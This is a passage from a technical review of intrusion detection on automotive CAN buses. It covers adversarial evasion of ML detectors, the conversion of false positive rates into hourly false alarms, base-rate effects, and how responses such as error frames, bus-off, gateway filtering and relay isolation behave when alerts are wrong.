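Aloraini and Javed assumed an attacker with full access to the detectors and added a fourth method, designed for decision trees, that produced the 89%. But this does not explain most of the difference. The simplest method, which both studies used with the same limits, made the Cardiff decision tree flag 68% of the altered frames. On ROAD, it never made any model flag more than 0.6%.

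The training data probably matter more. The Car-Hacking set contains 491,847 fuzzing frames, many with random payloads, and the Cardiff models also received the ID as input. They could therefore learn which payloads normally go with each ID and treat almost anything else as an attack. Shifting every byte of a harmless payload slightly makes it differ from the normal ones, and the models mostly labelled such frames as fuzzing or as forged gear and engine-speed messages. In ROAD's fuzzing attack, every forged frame has its bytes at their maximum, and most of the other attacks also repeat a few payloads. A model trained on these learns to recognise particular forged values, so it can miss a forged frame that has been changed slightly but rarely mistakes a changed harmless frame for an attack.

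If this explanation is right, the two results are compatible. A detector that treats unfamiliar payloads as attacks is more likely to catch new forgeries than one that recognises only known forgeries, but it is also easier to provoke into false alerts. For a system that acts on its alerts, the ability to catch unknown attacks therefore brings a risk that tests on unaltered traffic do not reveal.

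### How much the attacker has to know

Both studies assumed white-box access, in which the attacker knows the model and its parameters. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) measured how much this assumption matters for evasion on six detectors and two datasets. With the strongest method, a white-box attacker lowered recall, the share of forged frames detected, by about 31 percentage points on average. Attackers with partial knowledge (grey-box) or almost none (black-box) lowered it by about 10 points.

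An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute and craft frames that deceive it, hoping they will also deceive the real detector. Zenden and colleagues tried this on the Hyundai Sonata recordings from the Survival Analysis dataset. Frames altered to deceive a simple neural network also got past a vote of five other models and the convolutional network of Song and colleagues, especially in the flooding attack. Changing only the data bytes did not affect the convolutional network's results, because it reads only IDs. An LSTM that predicts the next message also held up, probably because the altered frames still broke the pattern between messages. However, the researchers had not designed the frames to deceive an LSTM, and it was the weakest of the four detectors on unaltered flooding traffic.

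In that experiment, the substitute and the real detectors learned from the same recordings, which an outsider would not have. In *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks*, Aloraini, Javed and Rana (2024) instead trained their substitute on traffic from the diagnostic port. Their altered frames cut one detector's F1 from 95% to 38% and a stronger one's from 97% to 79%. This approach depends on what traffic the car's diagnostic port carries. In the car Rajapaksha tested, the port carried only diagnostic messages, so an intruder would have had to tap the wiring elsewhere.

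White-box access would be hard for a lone thief to get, but less so for an organised group. A manufacturer would probably install the same detector in every car of a model, and anyone can buy one of those cars and try to extract the software. Valasek and Miller did comparable work when they replaced the firmware on the Jeep's radio chip. It seems prudent to plan for the model leaking and to treat the smaller losses under black-box conditions as the better case.

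### What altered frames would do in a real car

It is normal to assume that an attacker can choose any payload. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume an intruder who can observe traffic, manipulate payloads and carry out masquerades. But an intruder working through an ordinary CAN controller cannot edit a frame that another ECU is sending, so a frame altered to look harmless must be either an extra frame or a replacement for one from a silenced ECU. Extra frames disturb the timing, so a simple rule on the intervals between frames could catch most of ROAD's fabrication attacks even if the payload deceived a classifier. The missed-attack figures for evasion therefore matter most in a masquerade or when the intruder controls the genuine sender.

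A limit of 5 per byte also does not guarantee a small physical change. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) lists signals from a Kia Soul, including engine speed, which takes up two bytes and is recorded in steps of 0.25 revolutions per minute. Adding 5 to the lower byte changes the reading by 1.25 revolutions per minute, while adding 5 to the upper byte changes it by 320. The car's steering-angle message also carries a counter and a checksum in its payload, and a receiver that checks them would reject a frame if they were wrong. Neither Hossain and Moriano nor the Cardiff pair required altered frames to keep such fields valid.

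The altered forgeries may therefore no longer work as attacks. Hossain and Moriano do not claim that their frames keep their physical meaning, and Longari and colleagues found that some evasive frames lost the effect of the original attack. None of these studies tested its altered frames on a moving vehicle, so the missed-frame percentages probably overstate how many working attacks would get through. The loss of meaning matters much less to an intruder who wants a false alarm, because a frame that every ECU ignores can still trigger the detector. The intruder succeeds if the response affects more than that one frame.

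### What retraining repairs

The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers retrain the model on data that includes altered frames with the correct labels. Zenden and colleagues found that this almost removed the effect of the altered frames. The false positive rate of their simple neural network rose slightly, and the vote of five models did slightly worse on unaltered traffic. They tested the retrained models only against the attack method they had used for retraining.

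Retraining a detector to recognize attacks altered by one method may not protect it against other methods. When Dang and colleagues retrained a detector on examples from one method, it correctly classified 99% of the attacks altered by that method but only 15% to 25% of those altered by two others. Retraining on harder examples raised the lower figures to over 90%. Longari and colleagues warn that adversarial training may also increase false positives, which would be a bad trade-off for a system that acts on its alerts.

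Zenden's and Dang's groups altered only attack traffic, and neither Hossain and Moriano nor Aloraini and Javed retrained their models. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that retraining prevents induced false alarms. Retraining might reduce them, but training a model to classify slightly altered payloads as harmless also makes it easier for an intruder to hide forged ones.

Detectors that rely on different evidence are harder to deceive together, since changing a payload does not change the sender's voltage or the order of IDs. If either of two detectors can trigger a response, just as either can raise an alert in Khandelwal and Shreejith's design, an intruder has to deceive both to stay hidden but only one to provoke the response. Requiring both to agree makes hiding easier and provoking a response harder.

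## From error rate to false alarms per hour

A detector makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to provoke it. Papers usually report these as a false positive rate, the share of harmless frames or windows that the detector flags. An engineer deciding whether a car may act on its alerts needs to know how often that would happen wrongly in an hour of driving. The conversion is a single multiplication:

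false alarms per hour = false positive rate × decisions per hour

A bus with 2,000 frames a second carries 7.2 million frames an hour. A detector that classifies every frame and wrongly flags one harmless frame in 100,000, a rate of 0.00001, therefore raises 72 false alarms an hour. *can-fp* (2024), a study of false positives in automotive detectors, puts the same rate at about ten false alarms every ten minutes.

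The table applies the formula to detectors from earlier sections, assuming 2,000 frames a second throughout.

| Detector | False positive rate | Decisions per hour | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and Shreejith's frame classifier | at least 0.0011% | 7.2 million | at least 81 |
| Hossain and Moriano's neural network | 0.085% | 7.2 million | about 6,100 |
| Hossain and Moriano's tree models | 0.21% | 7.2 million | about 15,000 |
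| A detector with 25-millisecond windows | 0.1% | 144,000 | 144 |
| Khandelwal and Shreejith's autoencoder, on its worse car | 1.8% | 72,000 | about 1,300 |

The tree models' 15,000 false alarms an hour is about four a second. The autoencoder has a false positive rate more than eight times theirs but raises fewer than a tenth as many false alarms, because it makes one decision per 100 frames. Comparing false positive rates between designs therefore requires converting them to false alarms per hour. Alarms that warn of driver takeovers have the same problem. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), one threshold gave false alarms in 5.3% of short intervals but in 10.0% of the longer windows, and neither figure is a rate per hour of driving.

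The number of false alarms per hour also depends on the car. Tomlinson (2020), in *Detecting Cyber Attacks on the Automotive Controller Area Network*, recorded an average of 1,432 frames a second in one family car and 1,652 in another. At a false-alarm rate of 0.00001 per frame, the same frame-by-frame detector would raise about 52 false alarms an hour in the first car and 59 in the second.

To raise only one false alarm an hour, a detector needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.4 in ten million frames. Most tests are too short to confirm such a rate. The tree models were scored on 450,554 harmless frames, which is less than four minutes of traffic. Those frames also come from attack recordings made on a rolling road, so 15,000 false alarms an hour is only a rough guide to ordinary driving.

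### The chance that an alert is real

Very few cars are under attack at any moment, which limits how likely an alert is to indicate a real attack. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in general in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) restates it and argues that researchers still do not clearly understand what a low false alarm rate is.

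Let b be the base rate, the probability that a given hour of driving in a given car includes an attack. Let d be the probability that the detector raises an alert in an hour with an attack, and f the probability that it raises one in an hour without. Out of all car-hours, a share d × b contain both an attack and an alert, and a share f × (1 − b) contain an alert but no attack. The probability that an alert is real is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is Bayes' rule:

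P(attack | alert) = (d × b) / [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

Suppose a manufacturer has a million cars on the road, each driven for an hour a day, and an intruder attacks one of them each day. The base rate is one attack per million car-hours. Suppose also that the detector catches every attack and has a false alarm probability of 0.0001 per car-hour. This is an excellent detector, since each car would have a false alarm only about once in 27 years. Yet the fleet produces 100 false alerts a day and one true one, so the chance that any particular alert is real is 1 in 101, or about 1%.

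Better detection cannot help, because d is already 1. To make half the alerts real, the manufacturer would have to reduce f to one in a million car-hours. The frame-by-frame detectors in the table have far higher false alarm rates. At 72 false alarms per car-hour, the fleet would generate 72 million a day. Nearly every car would raise an alert every hour, so f would be close to 1. The formula would then give roughly the base rate, which means an alert would provide almost no information about whether an attack occurred in that hour.

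The figure of one attack a day is invented, and the true base rate is unknown. While attacks remain rare, the ratio of true to false alerts rises in proportion to the base rate. If thieves attacked 100 cars a day, the same excellent detector would give 100 true alerts and 100 false ones. The base rate also varies with circumstances. If a gang is stealing one model in one city, an alert from such a car there is more likely to be real than the fleet average suggests. Analysts at a vehicle security operations centre (VSOC), where a manufacturer reviews alerts from its fleet, can take this into account, but a car acting alone usually cannot. Clusters of alerts can also mislead analysts, since a faulty software update may trigger false alerts in thousands of cars on the same night.

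The vehicle security company PlaxidityX, in its blog post *IDS False Positives*, calls "alert noise" from false alerts one of the biggest challenges for detectors that report to such a centre. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, but the academic paper *Towards Practical Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* also finds that high false positive rates significantly reduce the practical value of current detectors.

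### Where false alarms come from

Many false alarms start with something harmless that the training data did not include. According to *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, differences in vehicle platform, ECU configuration and driving conditions can shift traffic away from what a detector learned.

A workshop diagnostic tool, for example, sends requests under IDs that may not appear in on-road traffic, and it can order ECUs to stop sending their normal messages. This traffic resembles an injection attack combined with a suspension attack. A software update involves similar traffic and can also make permanent changes. If an update shortens a message's cycle from 50 milliseconds to 20, a rule that flags gaps of less than half the old cycle will flag every frame with that ID, 50 times a second, until someone recalibrates the rule.

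Ageing parts change the traffic more slowly. A worn wheel-speed sensor may drop out or give noisy readings that no longer agree with engine speed and gear. A detector that checks this agreement correctly flags a problem, but it can't tell a fault from a forgery. Hard braking, which caused the false alarm in the autoencoder example, is also one of the worst moments for a wrong response. On ice, the wheels can spin faster than the car is moving. A driver who changes gear late produces combinations of road speed and engine speed that a cautious driver never does.

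Public recordings give a poor estimate of how much each of these contributes. ROAD, for instance, was published with its diagnostic messages deleted. But Tomlinson measured how much a detector's false alarms depend on the journey it was trained on. The detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal combinations of signals and flags anything outside it. Each version was trained on 8,000 records of signals related to the accelerator and tested on 1,000 harmless records from each of two journeys. Both journeys were in the same car, a few days apart, on a mixture of roads.

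| Training data | False positives per 1,000, 11-minute journey | False positives per 1,000, 8-minute journey |
|---|---|---|
| The 11-minute journey | 17 | 524 |
| The 11-minute journey and another of 8 minutes | 18 | 538 |
| Samples from an 82-minute journey | 184 | 157 |
| The 8-minute journey in the last column | 496 | 17 |

A detector trained on one drive flagged about half of the harmless records from the other. Adding a second journey to the training data did not help, and training on the long journey gave mediocre results on both. The problem was milder for signals related to speed. For these, the detector trained on the 11-minute journey made 14 false alarms on that journey and 34 on the other drive. The two scores of 17 are probably too favourable, because the training and test records came from the same few minutes. Even so, Tomlinson considered the numbers too high for a bus that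 carries more than 1,000 frames a second.

If a supervised model learns rules from quirks of its training recordings, those rules will also fire on harmless traffic that shares the quirks. *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) trained human-readable decision trees on common datasets and found that they tended to learn such rules. In *can-sleuth*, Kidmose, Kidmose and Meng (2025) tested sixteen machine-learning detectors on six datasets and found that some datasets cannot reveal when a detector has overfitted to one type of vehicle.

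Normal delays on the bus also cause false alarms. Tomlinson tested a timing rule that compared each gap between frames with the average gap for that ID, using one fixed tolerance for all IDs. On the five highest-priority IDs, it made no mistakes in either of the two cars. When it covered every ID, false alarms rose sharply in one car, where low-priority messages arrived less regularly. Some extra variation is expected because low-priority frames lose arbitration more often. A separate tolerance for each ID would probably help. *SAIDuCANT*, by Olufowobi and colleagues, goes further by basing its timing model on an analysis of how long each message can take to get through on a shared bus, and it treats any message that does not fit the model as an anomaly.

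Some false positives occur only because an attack is going on. *can-fp* reports that many of the false positives in its tests were genuine messages interleaved with forged ones. The forged frames disturbed the pattern around the genuine ones, and the models flagged both. *can-fp* argues that these errors should not count against a detector, because the detector has correctly found the attack and many countermeasures only need to know that one is in progress. Excluding them significantly lowered the false positive rate of several models.

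This is reasonable for a system that warns the driver, and these errors don't add to the hourly count in ordinary driving. But it is not reasonable for a system that destroys the frames it flags, because each error then removes a genuine message while the car is under attack. It also doesn't justify the tree models' four false alarms a second, because those models classify each frame from its data bytes alone, so neighbouring forged frames cannot affect the result.

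### Requiring several alerts

An engineer can reduce false alarms by waiting for k alerts among n frames before the system raises an alarm, and AUTOSAR's intrusion detection standard provides filters that work along these lines. If the detector flags each harmless frame with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least k alerts among n harmless frames is

P = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

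where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames out of n. When n × p is small, the first term dominates and P is close to C(n, k) × p^k.

Suppose p = 0.002, about the rate of the tree models, and an alarm requires 3 alerts among 10 consecutive frames with the same ID. There are 120 ways to choose 3 frames out of 10, so P is about 120 × 0.002³, or roughly one in a million. The bus carries 720,000 groups of ten frames an hour, which gives 0.7 false alarms an hour instead of 14,400. The frames must be grouped by ID because an intruder who adds 100 forged frames a second to a bus with 2,000 accounts for only about one frame in 21, and three of them would rarely fall among ten consecutive frames of all IDs.

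But the errors are not independent. The tree models always give the same answer for the same data bytes, and many CAN messages repeat the same bytes for seconds or minutes. If a model misclassifies one such payload in a message sent every 10 milliseconds, it raises 100 false alarms a second, and requiring 3 flagged frames out of 10 stops none of them. Harmless events also last longer than a group of frames. An emergency stop lasts a few seconds and a diagnostic session several minutes.

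Hossain and Moriano's results for individual recordings are consistent with this kind of clustering. Their decision tree wrongly flagged 0.01% of the harmless frames in recordings where the attack forged the reversing light's status as off, and 0.36% where it forged the status as on. Recordings of two of the six attack types contained about 95% of the false alarms but only two-thirds of the harmless frames.

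Suppose the average error rate is still 0.2%, but all the errors fall in bad spells that make up 0.4% of driving time, or about 14 seconds an hour. During these spells, the detector flags half of all frames at random.

| Alarm rule, per group of ten frames | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, errors in bad spells |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 alert | 14,300 | 2,880 |
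| At least 2 alerts | 128 | 2,850 |
| At least 3 alerts | 0.7 | 2,720 |
| At least 4 alerts | 0.002 | 2,390 |

With independent errors, each extra alert required cuts the number of false alarms by a factor of a hundred or more, but when errors come in bad spells, going from one alert to four removes only a sixth of them. If the system merged alarms that follow one another closely, and the 14 seconds came as five spells of about three seconds, the driver would get five false alarms an hour instead of thousands. That would be much better for an analyst reading a log, but a car that acts on alarms would still do something wrong five times an hour.

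Waiting for several alerts also delays the alarm. If three alerts are required and the intruder sends one forged frame per cycle, the earliest alarm comes two cycles after the first forged frame. For a message with a 10-millisecond cycle, that is 20 milliseconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 0.6 metres. For a message sent once a second, it is two seconds, during which the car travels 60 metres. Meanwhile, the receiving ECUs may act on the forged values. Checking the last ten frames after each new one, rather than waiting for a full group, gives the alarm at this earliest moment, but it raises about three times as many false alarms when errors are independent. A forged command to unlock the doors may need only one or two frames, which is too few to trigger the alarm.

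Missed detections cluster for the same reason as false alarms. If a model that looks only at the payload accepts a forged payload once, it accepts it every time, so more frames with that payload give it no further chance to catch the attack.

Combining detectors that use different evidence avoids some false alarms. Two detectors that each check 40 windows a second and flag 0.1% of the harmless ones will each raise 144 false alarms an hour. If their errors were independent, they would agree on a false alarm only about once in seven hours. But in the attack results described earlier, Rajapaksha's ID and payload models both had their highest false positive rate on the forged wiper message and no false positives on the forged parking brake, so some of their errors may share a cause. An engineer can check this by running both detectors on long attack-free drives and counting how often they raise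 an alert in the same window. If they agree much more often than the product of their separate rates predicts, the calculation for independent errors does not apply to that car.

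## Ways to act on an alert and what each does when the alert is wrong

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. The driver may never notice one destroyed frame, but if the system silences an ECU, the car loses every message that ECU sends. Researchers have built far more detectors than responses. Olufowobi, Hounsinou and Bloom (2019), in *Controller Area Network Intrusion Prevention System Leveraging Fault Recovery*, wrote that designers were "left to wonder how to utilize an IDS alert", and *CANTXSec* still describes what to do after detection as less investigated. According to *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), much of the published work offers only a limited set of predefined responses.

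### How long a detector has to stop a frame

An error frame can cancel a message only until the receivers accept it, which they do after bit 107 of a 108-bit standard frame with a full payload. The more of the message the detector has to read first, the less time remains to cancel it. The table ignores padding bits, which add a little time.

| Evidence the detector uses | Last bit it has to read | Bits left | Time left at 500 kbit/s |
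|---|---|---|---|
| ID and arrival time, full payload | 12 | 95 | 190 µs |
| ID and arrival time, no payload | 12 | 31 | 62 µs |
| Payload | 83 | 24 | 48 µs |
| A window of 50 frames | 83, in the 50th frame | 24, for the 50th frame only | 48 µs, for the 50th frame only |

CAN FD leaves less time after the payload, roughly 35 microseconds at common speeds, because it sends the checksum at its faster bit rate.

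Simple rules meet these deadlines easily. The timing rule that Olufowobi and colleagues built into a CAN controller takes at most 12.5 nanoseconds, while a single bit lasts 2 microseconds. Payload checks are harder to finish in time. D'Andrada, Freitas de Araujo-Filho and Campelo implemented an isolation forest in hardware so that it could finish before the end of the frame. Jichici and Groza classified and destroyed frames in real time on a high-end automotive controller.

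Khandelwal and Shreejith's neural network takes 0.25 milliseconds per frame and misses the deadline by about 200 microseconds. On a busy bus, the next frame is also nearly over by then, so the detector can act only against later frames.

A system that acts on frames after the one that triggered the alert may stop the wrong ones. Suppose an intruder sends one forged speed frame 1 ms after each genuine one. If the system responds to each forged frame by destroying the next frame with that ID, it will destroy a genuine frame every time. A system too slow to stop the forged frame itself has to block every frame with the ID, including the genuine ones, or identify the sender from other evidence such as voltage.

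### Destroying single frames

If the alert is right, an error frame keeps the forged value from reaching the brakes or the engine. But the sender retransmits automatically, so the defending device has to destroy each new attempt too.

Freitas De Araujo-Filho, Pinheiro and colleagues (2021), in *An efficient intrusion prevention system for CAN*, built such a system on a low-cost platform, with an isolation forest as the detector. It targets fuzzing and forged engine-speed and gear messages. Khandelwal and Shreejith warn that its false positives could disable critical functions, and add that nobody has validated it against flooding. Flooding would be a hard test because the attacker's ECU immediately retransmits every destroyed frame, which keeps the bus full until that ECU reaches bus-off.

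False positives are more serious if they repeat. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of frames at random, the ECU would immediately resend each destroyed frame, and the second copy would almost always get through, about a quarter of a millisecond late. But an isolation forest that uses only the payload gives the same bytes the same score every time. Resent frames are exact copies, so the device destroys each one.

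The genuine ECU goes into bus-off after the device destroys 32 copies of its frame in a row. The ECU's software will rarely replace the value in time to prevent this, because the 32 attempts take about 7 ms and few messages are sent that often. A single wrong score can therefore stop an ECU from transmitting. The designer could have the device stop after destroying three copies, which would limit the rise in the ECU's error counter to 24, but a forged frame would then get through on the fourth attempt.

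Under the CAN rules, destroying frames also raises the error counter of the device that does it. A receiver's counter rises by 1 when it detects an error, and by another 8 if the bus is still dominant just after its own error flag, which happens whenever one receiver sends its flag first and the others follow. A device that followed these rules would probably become error-passive after destroying about 15 frames in quick succession, and its flags could then no longer destroy frames. To destroy 32 frames in a row, it needs a controller that ignores this part of the rules.

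### Forcing a sender into bus-off

Some designs aim for bus-off deliberately, so that the attacker's ECU stops transmitting altogether. Olufowobi and colleagues destroy every suspect frame until the sender's counter passes 255. They recorded the sequence for one message on a 500 kbit/s bus:

| Time after the first destroyed frame | State of the sender |
|---|---|
| 2.7 ms | Counter at 128, error-passive |
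| 6.9 ms | Bus-off |
| 12.0 ms | Counters reset, free to transmit |
| 12 to 13 ms | First successful message |

If the alert was wrong, a genuine ECU has been silent for about 12 ms, and a message with a 10 ms cycle has missed one or two updates. Most receivers could probably tolerate that. But the error counter applies to the whole ECU, not to a single message, so all of its messages stop. If the brake ECU sends wheel speeds every 10 ms and a status report once a second, a false alert about the status report also cuts off the wheel speeds.

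The outage can last much longer than 12 ms. If the detector still flags the payload when the ECU returns, another 32 attempts fail and the ECU goes off again. If the false alarm continued for three seconds, the ECU would get almost nothing through. Some ECUs do not return by themselves, and Olufowobi and colleagues note that some may restart only when the driver switches the car off and on, or at a service station. A false alarm lasting 7 ms could silence such an ECU for the rest of the journey.

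An intruder can also turn the response against the genuine sender. For example, a device might destroy every frame that the half-cycle timing rule flags. In a 10 ms cycle, the rule flags any frame that arrives less than 5 ms after the last accepted one. The intruder sends a forged frame 7 ms after the first genuine one and then every 10 ms. Each attempt to send takes about 0.22 ms, as in the recording above.

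| Time | What happens | Genuine sender's counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Receivers accept the genuine frame | 0 |
| 7 ms | Receivers accept the forged frame | 0 |
| 10 to 12 ms | The device destroys about 10 attempts by the genuine sender, then accepts one | about 80 |
| 20 to 22 ms | The same again | about 165 |
| 30 to 32 ms | The same again | about 250 |
| 40 ms | One more failure | Bus-off |

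Within about 30 ms, the defence has silenced the genuine ECU while the forged frames keep arriving on schedule, which turns a fabrication attack into a masquerade. A stricter rule doesn't remove the problem. If the rule allows frames to arrive up to 1 ms early, the intruder can send 0.9 ms before the genuine frame is due. The device then rejects the genuine frame for the next 8 ms, which is long enough to force the genuine ECU into bus-off in a single cycle.

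Ohira, Desta and colleagues point out in *IVNPROTECT* (2023) that when a defender forces a node into bus-off, the other ECUs cannot distinguish it from a node with a fault. They receive no indication that an attack is under way, so they cannot respond to it, for example by handing an automated function back to the driver. The error frames that force the node off also delay other messages.

### Letting stronger evidence trigger the error frame

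The ECU that owns an ID can check whether it sent a given frame, whereas a statistical detector has to infer that the frame is forged. Dagan and Wool use this in Parrot, a system in which the owner watches for its own ID, destroys any frame it did not send, and typically drives the impostor into bus-off. Parrot keeps to the CAN protocol, so a manufacturer could add it through a software update. Olufowobi and colleagues acknowledge that schemes of this kind could in principle classify frames perfectly while the owner is uncompromised, though every protected ECU needs the new software. *CANTXSec* aims for similar certainty by monitoring when each ECU is active on the bus.

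Parrot fails if the intruder has already silenced the owner. *CANter* (Longari, Galletti and colleagues, 2025) addresses masquerades that begin by forcing the owner into bus-off. Its monitor reads the bus bit by bit and keeps its own copy of the protected ECU's error counter. When the copy reaches 256, the ECU must be off the bus, so any frame with one of its IDs is forged.

An attacker might try to hide by letting the victim send one valid frame after each corrupted one. CANter therefore has a second module that looks for frames arriving less than half a cycle after the previous one. In normal traffic, an early frame usually follows a late one, so the two gaps average out. When they don't, the module adds 8 to a running count. It subtracts 1 for each regular gap and raises an alert when the count exceeds 64.

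The researchers ran nine bench configurations 50 times each, and CANter caught every attack without a false alarm. The second module also raised no alarm on recorded attack-free traffic from another dataset. These tests are too short to establish a false-alarm rate per hour, and they include no response to the alerts. But evidence that an ID's owner is in bus-off would suit an error-frame response well. The owner cannot transmit in that state, so a device could destroy frames under its IDs without any risk of hitting a genuine one.

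### Filtering at the gateway or the sender

A gateway receives a complete frame on one bus before repeating it on another, so the 48-microsecond deadline does not apply. The gateway can hold each frame while a detector examines it, and drop any frame the detector flags. With Khandelwal and Shreejith's network, the hold would add 0.25 ms to each message, and the detector would be busy half the time at 2,000 frames a second.

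When an alert is wrong, dropping the frame at the gateway does less damage than destroying it with an error frame. The far bus loses the message, but receivers on the sender's own bus still get it. The sender's error counter does not change, so its other messages continue. The gateway can also resume forwarding as soon as the alert ends. However, a gateway can't stop a forged frame from reaching ECUs on the bus where the intruder sends it.

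Fixed rules at the gateway work without an alert. A list of the IDs that may cross from one bus to another, with a maximum rate for each, stops a radio from sending brake messages to another bus. The gateway wrongly blocks a message when the list is out of date, for example when a software update introduces a new ID that nobody adds to the list. Because the gateway blocks that message every time, ordinary testing should find the fault before the update reaches customers.

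Engineers can place similar limits inside the ECU that an intruder is most likely to compromise, such as one with a cellular connection. *CAN Disabler* (2026) describes a hardware device that blocks the transmit buffers the ECU's own software doesn't use, passes only the messages the ECU should send, and caps how often the ECU sends them. If malware rewrites the ECU's program, its messages still have to pass through the device.

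Ohira and colleagues put their filter in the Linux kernel's driver for the CAN controller. The filter discards any frame whose ID is not on the ECU's list of permitted IDs. To catch a flood that uses permitted IDs, it compares the last few IDs on the bus with a reference set (seven IDs in their example) and slows the ECU's transmissions if the pattern looks wrong. It isolates the ECU only after warning the other ECUs. In their tests, all the warnings got through while the same ECU was instructed to flood the bus, and the filter added about 9 microseconds of overhead. The protection depends on the attacker being unable to replace the signed kernel driver.

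Ohira and colleagues compare defences and rate filters in the ECU as harmless to genuine messages, and error frames and relays as harmful. That is fair for other ECUs' traffic, but a false alert would still slow or isolate the ECU that carries the filter. No other ECU would be affected, and the others could use the warning to identify why that ECU had stopped sending.

### Redirecting traffic through a switch

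Dang and colleagues propose redirecting suspect messages using software-defined networking, in which a central program called the controller sets where the network's switches forward each kind of message. When their detector reports an attack, the controller adds a rule to a switch, which then sends the attack traffic to a storage system for analysis. The driver also receives an alert.

The detector is an LSTM that reads 20 decoded signals from five engine and steering messages. The researchers cut 1,904 seconds of normal traffic from a Kia Soul into 1,894 ten-second windows, each starting one second after the previous one. In a random half of the windows, they picked one second and replaced the values of selected signals with random ones from anywhere in each signal's range. They trained on 80% of the windows and kept 10%, or 189, for the final test.

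The best versions reached 99.47% accuracy, which is one error in 189 test windows. (The paper's percentages fit 190 windows slightly better, but that would still mean one error.) Two versions trained without altered attacks had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.99, so the single error each made was probably a false alarm, among roughly 95 harmless windows. If the system judged a new window every second, that rate would mean about 38 false alarms an hour. An estimate based on one error is very uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to 200 an hour.

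The test was also easy. Neighbouring ten-second windows overlap by nine seconds, and the paper does not report whether neighbours of the test windows were kept out of the training set. The forged values ignored what the engine was doing, so most of them would have clashed with other signals, whereas a careful intruder would choose values close to the true ones.

Dang and colleagues tested the LSTM against attackers who know the model. Before retraining, it recognised 37% and 32% of attacks altered by two standard methods, and 1% of those altered by each of two stronger methods. Retraining on the hardest examples raised all four rates to about 99%. They did not test whether an intruder could provoke a redirection.

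They timed the system on GENI, a research network of ordinary computers, with six simulated ECUs:

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Sending the message | 5.36 ms |
| Detection | 1.60 ms |
| Changing the forwarding rule | 0.80 ms |
| Total | 7.76 ms |

The paper concludes that the system will not disturb the car, because the total delay is below the 10 ms between messages. This criterion is weak because a brake ECU would be working with values nearly 8 ms old, and because the figures are averages, while a control system has to allow for the slowest case. At 1.6 ms per decision, the detector could handle only about 625 messages a second if it processed them one at a time. That is enough for the five messages in the experiment, which together are sent 500 times a second, but not for a full bus.

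The timing also excludes the ten-second window of traffic that the LSTM classifies as a whole, and the test does not measure how soon after the first forged frame the classification changes. The classification also does not identify which message is at fault. The controller needs to divert specific traffic, but the paper does not explain how an alert about a whole window becomes a rule about a particular sender.

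The largest obstacle is the network itself, because a switch can redirect a message only if the message has to pass through it. On a CAN bus, all the ECUs share the same two wires, so each bit that one ECU sends reaches all the others almost immediately. By the time a switch attached to those wires had read a frame, the brake ECUs would have read it too. In the simulation, the messages travelled through the switch, so the controller could divert them.

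To build this in a car, a manufacturer would have to give each ECU, or at least each untrusted one, its own cable to a central switch. Groza, Popa and colleagues (2021), in *CANARY*, report that such star-shaped CAN networks are very rare in cars and that converting an existing car would require almost complete rewiring. The nearest equivalent in ordinary cars is the gateway, which can divert messages that pass between buses.

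Where a switch exists, a false alert diverts genuine engine messages to storage, and the brake ECUs stop receiving them. The sender's error counter does not change, and an analyst can later discover the mistake from the stored messages. The controller could also remove the rule as quickly as it was added, but the paper gives no condition for doing so.

### Cutting off part of the bus with relays

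CANARY changes the wiring during an attack. Groza and colleagues place relays, which are electrically operated switches, beside each ECU. Opening a pair of relays splits the bus in two and connects a 120-ohm resistor to the cut end to prevent signal reflections. A trusted computer called the Bus Guardian connects to both halves and copies legitimate frames between them. CANARY is one of the few defences that can limit a flood, because it physically separates the intruder from part of the network.

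The Bus Guardian finds the intruder by a binary search. It cuts the bus in the middle, watches which half the suspect frames come from, reconnects, and cuts that half next. With 32 ECUs this takes about five cuts. What it does next depends on where the intruder is:

- If the intruder has a section of the bus to itself, such as the diagnostic socket, the relays remove that section and nothing else suffers.
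- If the intruder is beside an ECU at the end of the bus, the relays cut off both. The car might lose its mirror controls, for example.
- If the intruder is beside an essential ECU in the middle, the relays attach that section to the left half and the right half in turn, for 100 ms each. A flood then blocks each half only half the time.

Groza and colleagues tested this on a laboratory bus with automotive controllers, replaying traffic from a high-end car with 90 IDs and a load of about 40%. Each relay movement takes about 5 ms and disturbs around a dozen frames, which the senders retransmit automatically. When the Bus Guardian could store up to 32 frames, none were lost in a fuzzing attack. Ohira and colleagues object that the relays corrupt genuine messages and that the hardware is expensive, but retransmission means the corrupted messages are only delayed. Groza and colleagues say that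 faster relays could shorten the disturbance to about the length of one frame. They did not install the relays in a real car.

A single false alert does little harm if the system only splits the bus, because the Bus Guardian keeps the two halves communicating. But the published search has no step for the case where neither half produces another suspect frame. After a one-off false alarm, it would keep cutting and reconnecting the bus at the same point, causing a disturbance each time. A time limit would fix this.

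Repeated false alerts about one genuine ECU are more serious, because the search would find that ECU and treat it as the intruder. CANARY's filter makes this unlikely for normal traffic, since it never rejects an ID it has learned. It would, however, reject new IDs from a workshop tool or a new software version. Groza and colleagues also warn about a simpler search that disconnects each section in turn, because an intruder could send frames that cause it to remove legitimate parts of the bus. Their own search avoids this by never disconnecting a section from both sides.

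*PanoptiCANs*, a later design from the same line of work, lets an isolated ECU keep receiving traffic from the rest of the network, which makes a wrong isolation less harmful. For example, a body controller that can still read the vehicle's speed can keep locking the doors at the right moment, even though no other ECU receives its messages.

### Restarting an ECU

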